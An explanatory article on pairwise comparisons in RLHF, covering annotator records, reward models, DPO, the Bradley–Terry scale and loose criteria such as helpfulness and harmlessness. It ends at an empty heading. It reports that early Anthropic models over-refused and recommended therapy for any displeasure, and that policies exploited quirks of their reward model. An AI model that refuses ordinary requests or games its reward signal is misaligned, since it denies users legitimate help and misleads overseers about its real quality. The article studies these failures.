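# Pairwise comparison in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how annotators are asked to choose, and what one annotator's choices can show

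## What an annotator does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, which alone does not make it a good assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this first stage, which continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then runs on into gambling law and plant breeders' rights. RLHF comes later. An annotator, a person whom a developer pays or asks to judge a model's responses, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A project may collect tens of thousands of these picks, and the finished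 model's behaviour depends on them.

### One pair, from prompt to record

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what "per capita" means. The model writes two responses, and an annotator sees them side by side:

- Response A: "Per capita means 'per person'. To get a country's income per capita, divide its total income by its population."
- Response B: "It's Latin for 'by heads'. People use it to mean 'for each person', as in 'coffee consumption per capita'."

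Above this pair stands the instruction "Choose the more helpful response", and below it are two buttons. She cannot go on until she presses one. A task of this kind is a forced choice: the annotator must pick a response and cannot answer "equal" or "don't know" (some interfaces do offer ties or graded scales). She likes the calculation in A. She also likes the Latin in B, since it would help her remember the meaning. After ten seconds she clicks A, and on another day she might have clicked B. The dataset gains this:

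| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| prompt | What does "per capita" mean? |
| chosen | Per capita means 'per person'. To get a country's income per capita, divide its total income by its population. |
| rejected | It's Latin for 'by heads'. People use it to mean 'for each person', as in 'coffee consumption per capita'. |

The record includes neither her hesitation nor her reason. A colleague who thought B pedantic and clicked A at once would have left the same record, as would someone who skimmed both responses and pressed the left button. The record also labels B "rejected", a harsh term for a response she found perfectly good.

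In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early project at OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) stored the prompt, the responses on offer and the number of the one the annotator picked. Sometimes annotators give more information than the training uses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe an interface at Anthropic on which annotators could also show how strongly they preferred a response. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest strength of preference and treated all the others as wins of equal weight.

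The record usually also omits the annotator's identity. Developers often know who their annotators are. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of their data, and they kept in touch with their best annotators over Slack and email. But the training formula doesn't include this information. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula in which a judgement consists of a text, two summaries of it and the index of the winner. If two annotators have opposite tastes, the formula treats their choices as if one inconsistent person had made them.

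### How the records train a language model

In the classic version of RLHF, annotators' recorded choices influence the language model through a reward model, a separate model that learns from those choices to give any response a numerical score. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the sequence that most later accounts follow. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on a larger set of prompts (33,000 in the training data), and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. In the last stage, the researchers trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels, using only the reward model to score its responses. Most of the language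 model's feedback about human preference is therefore the reward model's estimate of what an annotator would have picked.

To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took a copy of a language model and added a new output layer that produces a single number. The copy scores the chosen and the rejected response, and training adjusts it to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other. The adjustment is tiny if the chosen response already leads by a wide margin and large if the rejected one scores higher. This method relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of choosing a response depends only on the difference between the two scores.

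Training on the "per capita" record raises A's score and lowers B's. It also changes the scores of other responses that resemble A or B. Because the record doesn't include the annotator's reason, the reward model might learn to give higher scores to worked calculations, to plain definitions without etymology, or to answers that open by repeating the user's term. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires many more records, and works only if the features don't always appear together.

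Reinforcement learning then takes over. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it as a whole, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO, in these early projects) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left to itself, this process would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

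R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the model in training, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the model before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that earlier model. For a response that has become ten times more likely, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text annotators chose between, because the reward model's scores for other kinds of text are extrapolations.

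Bai and colleagues tested how far one can trust a reward model's scores. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against only one of the two. The two reward models gave similar average scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the other, so some of the apparent gain came from quirks of that reward model. A common remedy is to have annotators compare new responses from the improved model and then retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that, for summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred a model trained with such updates 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's output.

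A newer method does without the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the fact that the penalised objective above has a known best solution. The ideal model gives each response its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, that equation gives the score in terms of the model's own probabilities:

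r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, which both responses in a pair share, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it. The developer can then train the language model directly on the records, raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with each measured against its value before training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The annotator would notice no difference, since the method uses the same clicks and the same three fields.

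### Where the task comes from

Forced choice is much older than AI. Gustav Fechner developed it in the nineteenth century for psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, a very dim light appears in the top or bottom half of a display, and the observer must answer "top" or "bottom" every time, even after seeing nothing. This is useful because people who would honestly report seeing nothing can often still name the correct half at a rate far above chance, which a "don't know" answer would hide. But the experimenter knows where the light was, and so can tell weak perception from guessing.

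The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), extended comparison to qualities with no known correct answer, such as the excellence of a handwriting sample. He began with a single observer who compares the same two samples many times. The observer's impression of each sample fluctuates, so sometimes A seems better and sometimes B. If the samples are nearly equal on the observer's inner scale, the observer will choose each about half the time, and if they are far apart, the observer will almost always choose the same one. How often the observer chooses A therefore measures the distance between the samples, which is zero at 50%. In Thurstone's simplest case, where impressions of every sample fluctuate equally, an observer who prefers A in 84% of trials places A about 1.4 units above B, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions of a single sample.

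Thurstone was clear that these proportions have nothing to do with being correct. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, he calls them proportions of similar judgements, and he preferred to leave out the answers "equal" and "doubtful". He used an observer's inconsistency, which a modern developer might want to remove from a dataset, to measure how far apart the items were. An observer who never wavered would give him only their order.

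RLHF adopted Thurstone's scale but mostly dropped the repeated comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, sent 5% of their queries to five different annotators to estimate agreement, and did not plan repeats for the rest. Thurstone did allow for a group of judges who each compare a pair once, and he thought this reasonable as long as the judges do not split into groups that favour or dislike particular features of a sample. That is a lot to assume of annotators whose only shared instruction is to pick the more helpful answer.

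The modern line of work begins with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Annotators watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and had to "select the one in which better things happen". They had a short guide for each robot or game, for example that the robot's centre should move to the right. They took three to five seconds on average to answer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, the system needed 700 comparisons to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the system failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

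Annotators were not strictly forced to choose, since they could press one key for "tie" and another for "can't tell". The researchers counted a tie as half a win for each clip and discarded every "can't tell". They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because they reasoned that people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the right choice is. The field's founding paper therefore partly allowed for indifference and error, which a record of only "chosen" and "rejected" does not.

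Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text two years later, with GPT-2. Their annotators picked the best of four continuations and could reply only with its number. For simple matters of style, 5,000 choices were enough to train a model whose text people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that some annotators had been checking for copied text as a quick way to judge accuracy, which would have taught the models to copy.

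Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the annotators more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Annotators then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The first figure is high partly because the project trained annotators to agree with the researchers. Summaries from their smaller model trained with human feedback beat the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained without it.

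By 2022, annotators were comparing responses to open-ended requests. Annotators at OpenAI preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model, trained by the sequence described above, to that of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their annotators and themselves. At Anthropic, annotators chatted with the model about anything they liked, saw two responses at each turn, and continued the conversation from the one they picked. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

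### Why compare at all?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone has to write a formula for success instead of comparing attempts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and the robot could satisfy a simple formula while still ruining the egg. Recognising a better attempt is much easier. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without defining a backflip mathematically. Lambert makes a similar argument about text in *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book. He argues that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

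The case against absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than its influence suggests. Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, but they give no measurements of either. In their training experiments, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores for the simulated robots, while neither method was consistently ahead in the Atari games. A program with access to the true reward supplied those labels, so the results concern how the system learns and don't show how well people use a rating scale. Ziegler and colleagues report in a footnote that people in early trials struggled to make consistent fine distinctions with absolute numbers, and that comparisons were "almost as useful" on artificial tasks. The word "almost" implies that a good score would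 carry somewhat more information, but comparisons were chosen because people seemed unable to supply good scores.

### Human comparisons in 2026

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, "RLHF" meant nearly everything developers do to a language model after its initial training. Lambert, who has commissioned human data while working at the AI company Hugging Face, now describes it as one part of a longer process. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then train it on preferences, mostly to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLHF is still the dominant method for this. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests.

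If Lambert's division is right, human annotators now work more on pairs like the one about "per capita", where both answers are correct and differ in tone, clarity or emphasis. Someone can check whether an annotator chose the wrong answer to a sum, but it is not obvious what a wrong choice would be in a pair like this.

Not all preferences come from people. In AI feedback, a language model reads the pair and chooses the better response in place of an annotator. Developers also have models grade responses against rubrics, which are lists of requirements for one particular prompt. Lambert counts this as AI feedback too. Other pairs need no judge. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and mark the lowercase response as chosen. According to Lambert, such pairs can work better than pairs that someone has judged for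 quality, at least in narrow domains. They go into the same "chosen" and "rejected" fields as pairs judged by people.

Users of finished products also compare responses. Lambert shows an example in which ChatGPT offered a user two responses from different test versions. The responses are so alike that he takes the example as a reminder of how noisy such data is. Other products collect a thumbs up or down on a single response. Users ask their own questions and know what they wanted, which a paid annotator often has to guess, but nobody has trained them or told them in detail what to judge.

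Paid annotation is still a sizeable trade. Lambert describes a typical contract as worth about $500,000 and delivered in batches, with the buyer throwing out much of the first batches while the two sides work out what they want. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a given commercial model relies on these human choices relative to AI-made ones, and Lambert considers the right balance between the two an open question. Very few developers of open models release their human preference data along with the method of collection; his best examples are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA. OpenAI has published a description of how it intends its models to behave, but Lambert says hardly anyone outside the companies can check whether the annotators' data produces that behaviour.

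## What the annotator is told to judge: "helpful", "harmless" and other loose criteria

Whether A or B is the better answer about "per capita" depends on what "more helpful" means. In their 2022 project at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let the annotators decide what it meant. They wanted to test a training method, not define "helpful" or "harmless". They hoped that a large, varied dataset built on many people's intuitions would be as useful as a smaller one they had checked more carefully.

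### Two questions at Anthropic

Annotators worked in one of two modes. In helpfulness mode, they asked the model for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest of its two responses. In red-teaming mode, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. The first batch of data contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

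The researchers did give some guidance. They told annotators that lying isn't helpful. In a page of expanded instructions, they added that being helpful might include showing empathy when a user describes a difficult personal situation, whereas a user with a practical question wants a concise answer. In one worked example, a user who has a cat has just got a dog. A model that passes on advice from its son Cody, who grew up with three cats and two dogs, is dishonest because it has no son. A model that asks for a description of the pets is friendly but wastes the user's time. In a later message, the researchers suggested that regular annotators treat factual errors as harmful, so honesty could count towards either criterion.

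The expanded instructions warned annotators to be suspicious of any web link, because the model often made links up. Annotators still often preferred responses with links that didn't work, so it is unclear how far the instructions shaped their choices.

### How "more harmful" led to refusals

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected the harmlessness data.

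Suppose a red-teaming annotator asks how to open a neighbour's lock. One response sketches a method and the other is "I can't answer that." She picks the method because it is more harmful. The researchers want the reward model to score harmless responses higher, so they reverse her choice in training and treat the refusal as the preferred response. In this example, the reversal teaches the reward model a sensible preference.

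But the conversation continues from the response she picked. Her next message builds on the method, and the model writes two more replies in a conversation where it has already cooperated. She again picks the worse one. A few turns later she may be choosing between two bad replies, and her choice shows only which is worse.

The data lacks the reply a thoughtful person would give, such as explaining why they won't help with a neighbour's lock and asking whether someone is locked out. Bai and colleagues call a model that can do this, and perhaps even talk the user out of a bad plan, a "hostage negotiator". If such a reply appeared next to a bare refusal, the annotator would have no reason to favour it based on the question she is asked. She might mark it as the more harmful of the two because it contains more about locks.

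Reinforcement learning then made the problem worse. To refuse, a model only has to recognise a harmful request, which is much easier than learning to be useful. The researchers found that their model's harmlessness scores had climbed to the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well below the top of theirs.

Asking annotators to pick the less harmful response might not have been enough, because a bare refusal is arguably the least harmful response and could still have won most of the time. In early versions of the experiment, annotators also got confused when they had to provoke bad behaviour and then pick the least harmful result. Bai and colleagues therefore planned to ask for the best possible response instead. They didn't run an experiment comparing these rules, so their explanation is plausible but untested. In the meantime, they partly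 fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which suggests that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness training also mattered.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one of them did much worse than chance on the other. When a user asks for something dangerous, the response that best follows the request is often the most harmful one, so someone has to decide which criterion takes priority.

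### Written definitions and an order of priority

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI defined these criteria in their instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps with the task. Annotators should give credit for answering the question the user meant to ask, and should not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people, and no damage to property or to institutions that people depend on.

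For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness. An annotator could rank the more helpful output first only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

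However, this order applied only to the final evaluation. When annotators produced the training data, the researchers had them put helpfulness first. If the two responses to a dangerous request are a full answer and a polite refusal, an annotator following the training order picks the full answer. The same annotator picks the refusal under the evaluation order, without having made a mistake or changed her tastes.

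Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse. Different applications carry different risks, and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. These worries are reasonable, and Anthropic's experience supports the last one. Still, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on choices made under a different order of priorities from the one used in evaluation, which they described as the one they really cared about.

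Annotators also had to decide for themselves what "much more helpful" and "slightly less truthful" meant, and the instructions end by asking for their best judgement. The researchers stopped asking whether an output was "potentially harmful" because annotators could only speculate about how someone would use it. Toxic text, for instance, might help a developer build a better toxicity filter. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

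The researchers also passed on their idea of quality through hiring. Candidates ranked outputs in a test, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. A candidate with a very different view of a good answer was therefore less likely to be hired, regardless of the instructions.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind asked annotators much narrower questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, describe Sparrow, a chatbot that can support its answers with evidence from the web. They divided good behaviour into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had.

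To test whether narrower questions produce more agreement, the researchers collected two kinds of judgement on the same dialogues. One was whether Sparrow had broken a general rule against harm. The other was about specific harms, and the researchers merged those answers into a single verdict on whether Sparrow had broken any of the specific rules. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.53 for the specific rules (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) and 0.37 for the general one (0.29 to 0.46). This is good evidence that specific questions help, although agreement was still far from perfect. The researchers had discarded "unsure" ratings, so the figures leave out some of the hardest judgements.

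Specific rules also helped classifiers detect violations. Glaese and colleagues trained two classifiers using 538 dialogues that annotators had judged against specific rules. They gave one classifier the rule to check and trained the other to detect violations in general. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that didn't, the classifier with the rule scored the one that broke it higher about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general classifier. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. Both classifiers learned from the same human judgements, so the improvement comes from giving the classifier the rule and isn't further evidence about annotators.

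Separate rules also let a developer change how much each rule counts without collecting new data, for example after deciding that financial advice matters less than threats. This is impossible if each annotator has combined everything into one choice. However, separate rules require more labour from annotators. Glaese and colleagues believe that a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind, and they never asked about more than five at once.

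Even specific rules need interpreting. In one conversation, a user who wanted a boyfriend asked Sparrow for someone "kind and caring, like you", and Sparrow replied that it was clearly not a male. The researchers discussed on Slack whether this was acceptable. One thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, but agreed that it hadn't when a colleague pointed this out. Another then noticed that Sparrow had failed to make clear that it has no gender. Several experts needed a discussion to judge a few lines that an annotator would normally judge alone.

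Sparrow also kept the loose question. In a separate task, annotators picked the reply they thought best from several, and the researchers used these choices as their measure of helpfulness.

### Asking about helpfulness and safety separately

A middle course is to keep the two broad criteria but ask about each separately, as *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, one response might be a well-organised answer and another might refuse and mention the legal risks. An annotator should rank the answer higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness.

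For comparison, the researchers had annotators give one overall preference on responses from the first round of the project. Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time on this question, against 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when the two were judged separately. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the data and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

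The gap in agreement is larger after accounting for chance. If two people who choose at random agree half the time, then 61.65% is about 23% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while 69.00% is 38% of the way and 66.53% is 33%. An obvious explanation is that separate questions don't require annotators to weigh helpfulness against safety. Two annotators can agree that the serial-killer answer is more helpful and the refusal safer, but still disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently.

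But the comparison doesn't establish that this is the cause. Dai and colleagues report the three rates without the number of pairs or any margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chance. Training may also have contributed, since people can learn to agree on a distinction they would never have drawn themselves. In early consultations, the researchers found that annotators could struggle with "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote a guide to explain the difference. They kept only 70 of about 200 candidates, and all 70 had matched the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time. Many of the prompts were also about safety, where the two criteria often conflict. For a pair like the one about "per capita", separating the questions would probably change little.

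Separate answers also leave open which response the model should give. In Safe RLHF, the training formula settles this:

min_θ max_{λ ≥ 0} [−J_R(θ) + λ J_C(θ)]

Here θ stands for the language model's parameters, J_R for its average helpfulness score, and J_C for its average harmfulness score relative to a limit that the researchers set. While the model is over the limit, λ grows and harm counts for more. Once the model is under it, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more. The researchers tightened the limit after the first round. The developers, rather than the annotators, now weigh helpfulness against harm by choosing this limit, which other people can at least see and dispute.

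*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts some of this weighing back into the safety question. It deals with models that handle images as well as text, and reports that annotators disagree about whether a response is safe because they focus on different parts of an image. Its labels therefore include grades of harm (minor, moderate and severe), and its safety scores run from −3 to 3. Harmful responses get negative scores, a bare refusal gets 0 or 1, and only a response that offers stronger advice or warnings can get 2 or 3.

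On this scale, the "hostage negotiator" ranks above the model that merely says no, a preference the Anthropic data lacked. But good advice also makes a response more helpful, so the two criteria overlap again. Ji and colleagues introduce this stage by citing evidence that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, matches human annotators, which suggests that GPT-4o applied the scale rather than people.

### One word, three readings

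Annotators can disagree about helpfulness even when safety doesn't come into it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user writes, "I have a job interview tomorrow and I'm terrified," and the model offers two responses:

- Response A: "Fear before an interview is a stress response. Adrenaline raises your heart rate and makes it harder to concentrate. This usually eases once you've been talking for a few minutes."
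- Response B: "That sounds hard, and it makes sense to be scared of something you care about. Tonight, ask a friend to listen while you practise explaining why you want the job."

The annotator who reads "helpful" as informative picks A, because it explains what is happening. The one who reads it as supportive picks B for its sympathy. The one who reads it as actionable also picks B, because it advises practising and A gives the user nothing to do. If that advice were in A instead, the third annotator would switch to A and the other two would probably keep their choices.

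All three annotators can be consistent. Each could give the same answer about the same pair next month, and each could apply one standard to hundreds of other pairs. Checking each annotator's consistency would therefore reveal nothing unusual.

The result still depends on which annotators are asked. If six of ten annotators look for information, two for support and two for action, A wins by six to four. If three of the six are replaced with people who look for support, B wins by seven to three, even though nobody has changed their mind and the responses are the same. The dataset would show only that A was chosen more often in one case and B in the other.

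Psychologists who design tests call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it should be handled differently from a real difference in values. The developer might train a chatbot to adapt to each user if annotators want different things from it, but should fix the question if they have only understood a word differently. To find out which is the case, the researchers suggest testing statistically whether groups respond differently to the same items, or asking annotators how they understood the criterion.

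Ghafouri and colleagues offer the three readings as an illustration and don't count how many annotators hold each one. Disagreements about meaning are also harder to separate from disagreements about values than their argument requires. Someone who picks B may define "helpful" as supportive, or may share the other annotators' definition and think that a frightened person needs sympathy more than facts. Narrower questions would help a little. If everyone agrees that A is more informative and B more supportive, they disagree only about what "helpful" should mean for this user, and the developer can settle that in the instructions.

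Anthropic's expanded instructions called for empathy in response to personal difficulties and concise answers to practical questions, but a message about a frightening interview presents both a personal difficulty and a practical question.

### Should the criterion be loose?

The main argument for loose criteria, as for comparison itself, is that people can judge many things they can't define. A definition of a good joke or a tactful email would leave out most of what matters, and annotators who followed it closely might make worse choices than those who trusted their own judgement.

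There is some evidence that loose instructions can work. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons designed to check for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It picked the intended response 86% of the time, while other researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. The annotators' choices don't account for all of this result, because the model had already had a round of preference training before it was trained on their choices. But the researchers had never defined what they wanted for the annotators, and the model still clearly learned much of it from their choices.

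In three of its worst mistakes, though, it confidently preferred a sophisticated but misleading response to an honest admission of ignorance. One of these concerned how US presidential elections work. The intended winner was an apology and a suggestion to try Google, which was honest but almost useless. The intended loser was a detailed explanation with subtle errors. Annotators had instructions to reward responses that were "helpful and honest", but those words alone don't specify which quality should take priority when a response has only one of them.

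The main objection to loose criteria is that annotators end up making policy without anyone seeing them do it. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues (2025) call the freedom annotators have in applying principles "alignment discretion". They sort pairs of responses by what the principles imply. In a consensus, every principle favours the same response, so the annotator has nothing to decide. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses, so the annotator's choice puts one principle above another. In a case of indifference, no principle gives useful guidance, and no known principle can explain the choice.

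The principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness conflict in the serial-killer pair. The "per capita" pair is close to indifference, since both responses are accurate, harmless and useful. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), a paper on how people and models interpret such principles, Buyl and colleagues found that conflict and indifference account for a surprisingly large part of the training data. If so, annotators routinely use discretion in their job, which at Anthropic fell mostly to a small group.

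Annotators also disagreed in cases of consensus, where the principles agreed and should have settled the choice. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* treats it as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles, and concludes that the principles annotators apply can differ a good deal from the written ones. That seems right, but an annotator might also have clicked the wrong button or cared about a quality that wasn't on the list.

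Developers can reduce discretion by changing the principles or the pairs they send to annotators. An order of priority like OpenAI's resolves some conflicts but not indifference. Adding a principle, such as "prefer the shorter answer", can resolve indifference, but it creates conflicts wherever the longer answer is more accurate. A rubric for a single prompt can be more precise. For the interview message, it might require the response to suggest one thing the user can do tonight, which would make B the clear winner. But the developer would then have chosen the actionable reading for everyone who sends a message like that.

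## From choices to scores: how much one comparison says

Whatever the annotator takes "more helpful" to mean, her click only names a winner, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every response. Most reward models get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 5 to 99.3%. Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

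To train a reward model, developers minimise the average of this loss over all the records:

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.29 if the chosen response scores 1.10 higher than the other and rises to 1.39 if it scores 1.10 lower.

Lambert points out that the logarithm matters because maximising the average probability of the annotator's choices would give a different result. Suppose she sees the same pair many times and picks A in 75% of cases. A reward model that put 100% on A would give her choices an average probability of 75%, while one that correctly put 75% on A would average only 62.5%. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes so heavily that 75% becomes the best prediction. Each choice of A widens A's lead in score and each choice of B narrows it, and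 these effects balance when the lead is ln 3, or about 1.10.

### A prediction that choices could refute

Suppose the annotator also picks B over a third response, C, 75% of the time. B then leads C by 1.10 and A leads C by 2.20, so the model predicts that she will pick A over C 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same result. She favours A over B and B over C by 3 to 1 each, so she should favour A over C by 9 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show that this multiplication rule, together with the idea that each item has a single strength, is enough to derive the Bradley–Terry formula.

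To test the rule, someone would have to ask her about A and C many times, with the repeats spaced out or disguised so that she doesn't just remember her last answer. If she judged each of the three pairs 100 times and picked A over C only 75 times, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance and would be evidence against the model. A result of 85 would be well within the margin of error.

A cycle would be a more dramatic failure. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter response unless she notices a difference in accuracy. A is the shortest and C the longest, but B is slightly more accurate than A, and C slightly more accurate than B. She doesn't notice these small differences, so she picks A over B and B over C because they are shorter. She does notice the larger difference in accuracy between A and C, so she picks C over A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes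 cycles in human preferences to different qualities dominating different comparisons.

An annotator may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but no three scores can reproduce that pattern. If the dataset contains each of these choices equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. It then predicts a 50% chance of either choice for every pair, even though the annotator always makes the same choice for each one.

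### What the scores leave open

Only differences between scores affect the predictions. If a developer added 10 to the score of every response to "What does 'per capita' mean?", the probabilities would stay the same, since both responses in a pair would gain 10. Comparisons within a prompt therefore can't show whether a score of 7 on one prompt is better than a score of 3 on another. The prompt-only term in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) cancels because it also adds the same amount to both scores.

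The unit of the scale depends on how much annotators' impressions fluctuate. Suppose two annotators both consider A better than B by the same margin, but one is tired and her impressions fluctuate twice as much. If the alert annotator picks A 75% of the time, the tired one picks it about 63% of the time. A reward model would learn a gap of 1.10 from the alert annotator's choices and 0.55 from the tired one's. Thurstone set both the zero and the unit of his scale by convention, using one sample as the zero and the fluctuation in people's impressions of that sample as the unit.

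The size of a gap determines how far training moves the language model. Under the penalised objective described earlier, the ideal model multiplies each response's old probability by exp(r/β). If β is 0.5, a gap of 1.10 makes A nine times more probable relative to B than it was before. The tired annotator's gap of 0.55 makes it only three times more probable, the same result as keeping the gap at 1.10 and doubling the penalty.

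Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread, which removes an overall difference of this kind. But if annotators waver more over poetry than over arithmetic, a single rescaling won't correct for that, and the gaps between rewards will be smaller for poetry even if people care about it just as much.

### Strength from inconsistency

The Bradley–Terry model, like Thurstone's scale, uses inconsistency in people's choices to estimate the gap between two responses. If an annotator picked A over B every time, her choices would show that she prefers A, but not by how much. The best-fitting gap would be infinite, because every increase lowers the loss a little further.

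*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates why this is odd with two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large, even though almost anyone would say the medical correction matters far more.

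The model measures how reliably people can tell that one response is better, which is related to how much they care but isn't the same. In many ordinary cases the two probably go together. For example, people waver between two decent definitions of "per capita" partly because little depends on the choice. The two don't go together when a trivial difference is easy to see, or when an important one, such as a subtle error in a drug dose, is hard to see.

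The strength of a preference is worth knowing as well as its direction. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that usually works well but is occasionally catastrophic. The order of the outcomes isn't enough to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Strength also helps a reward model learn about pairs that nobody has judged. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, B is probably better than C.

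### When each pair gets one judgement

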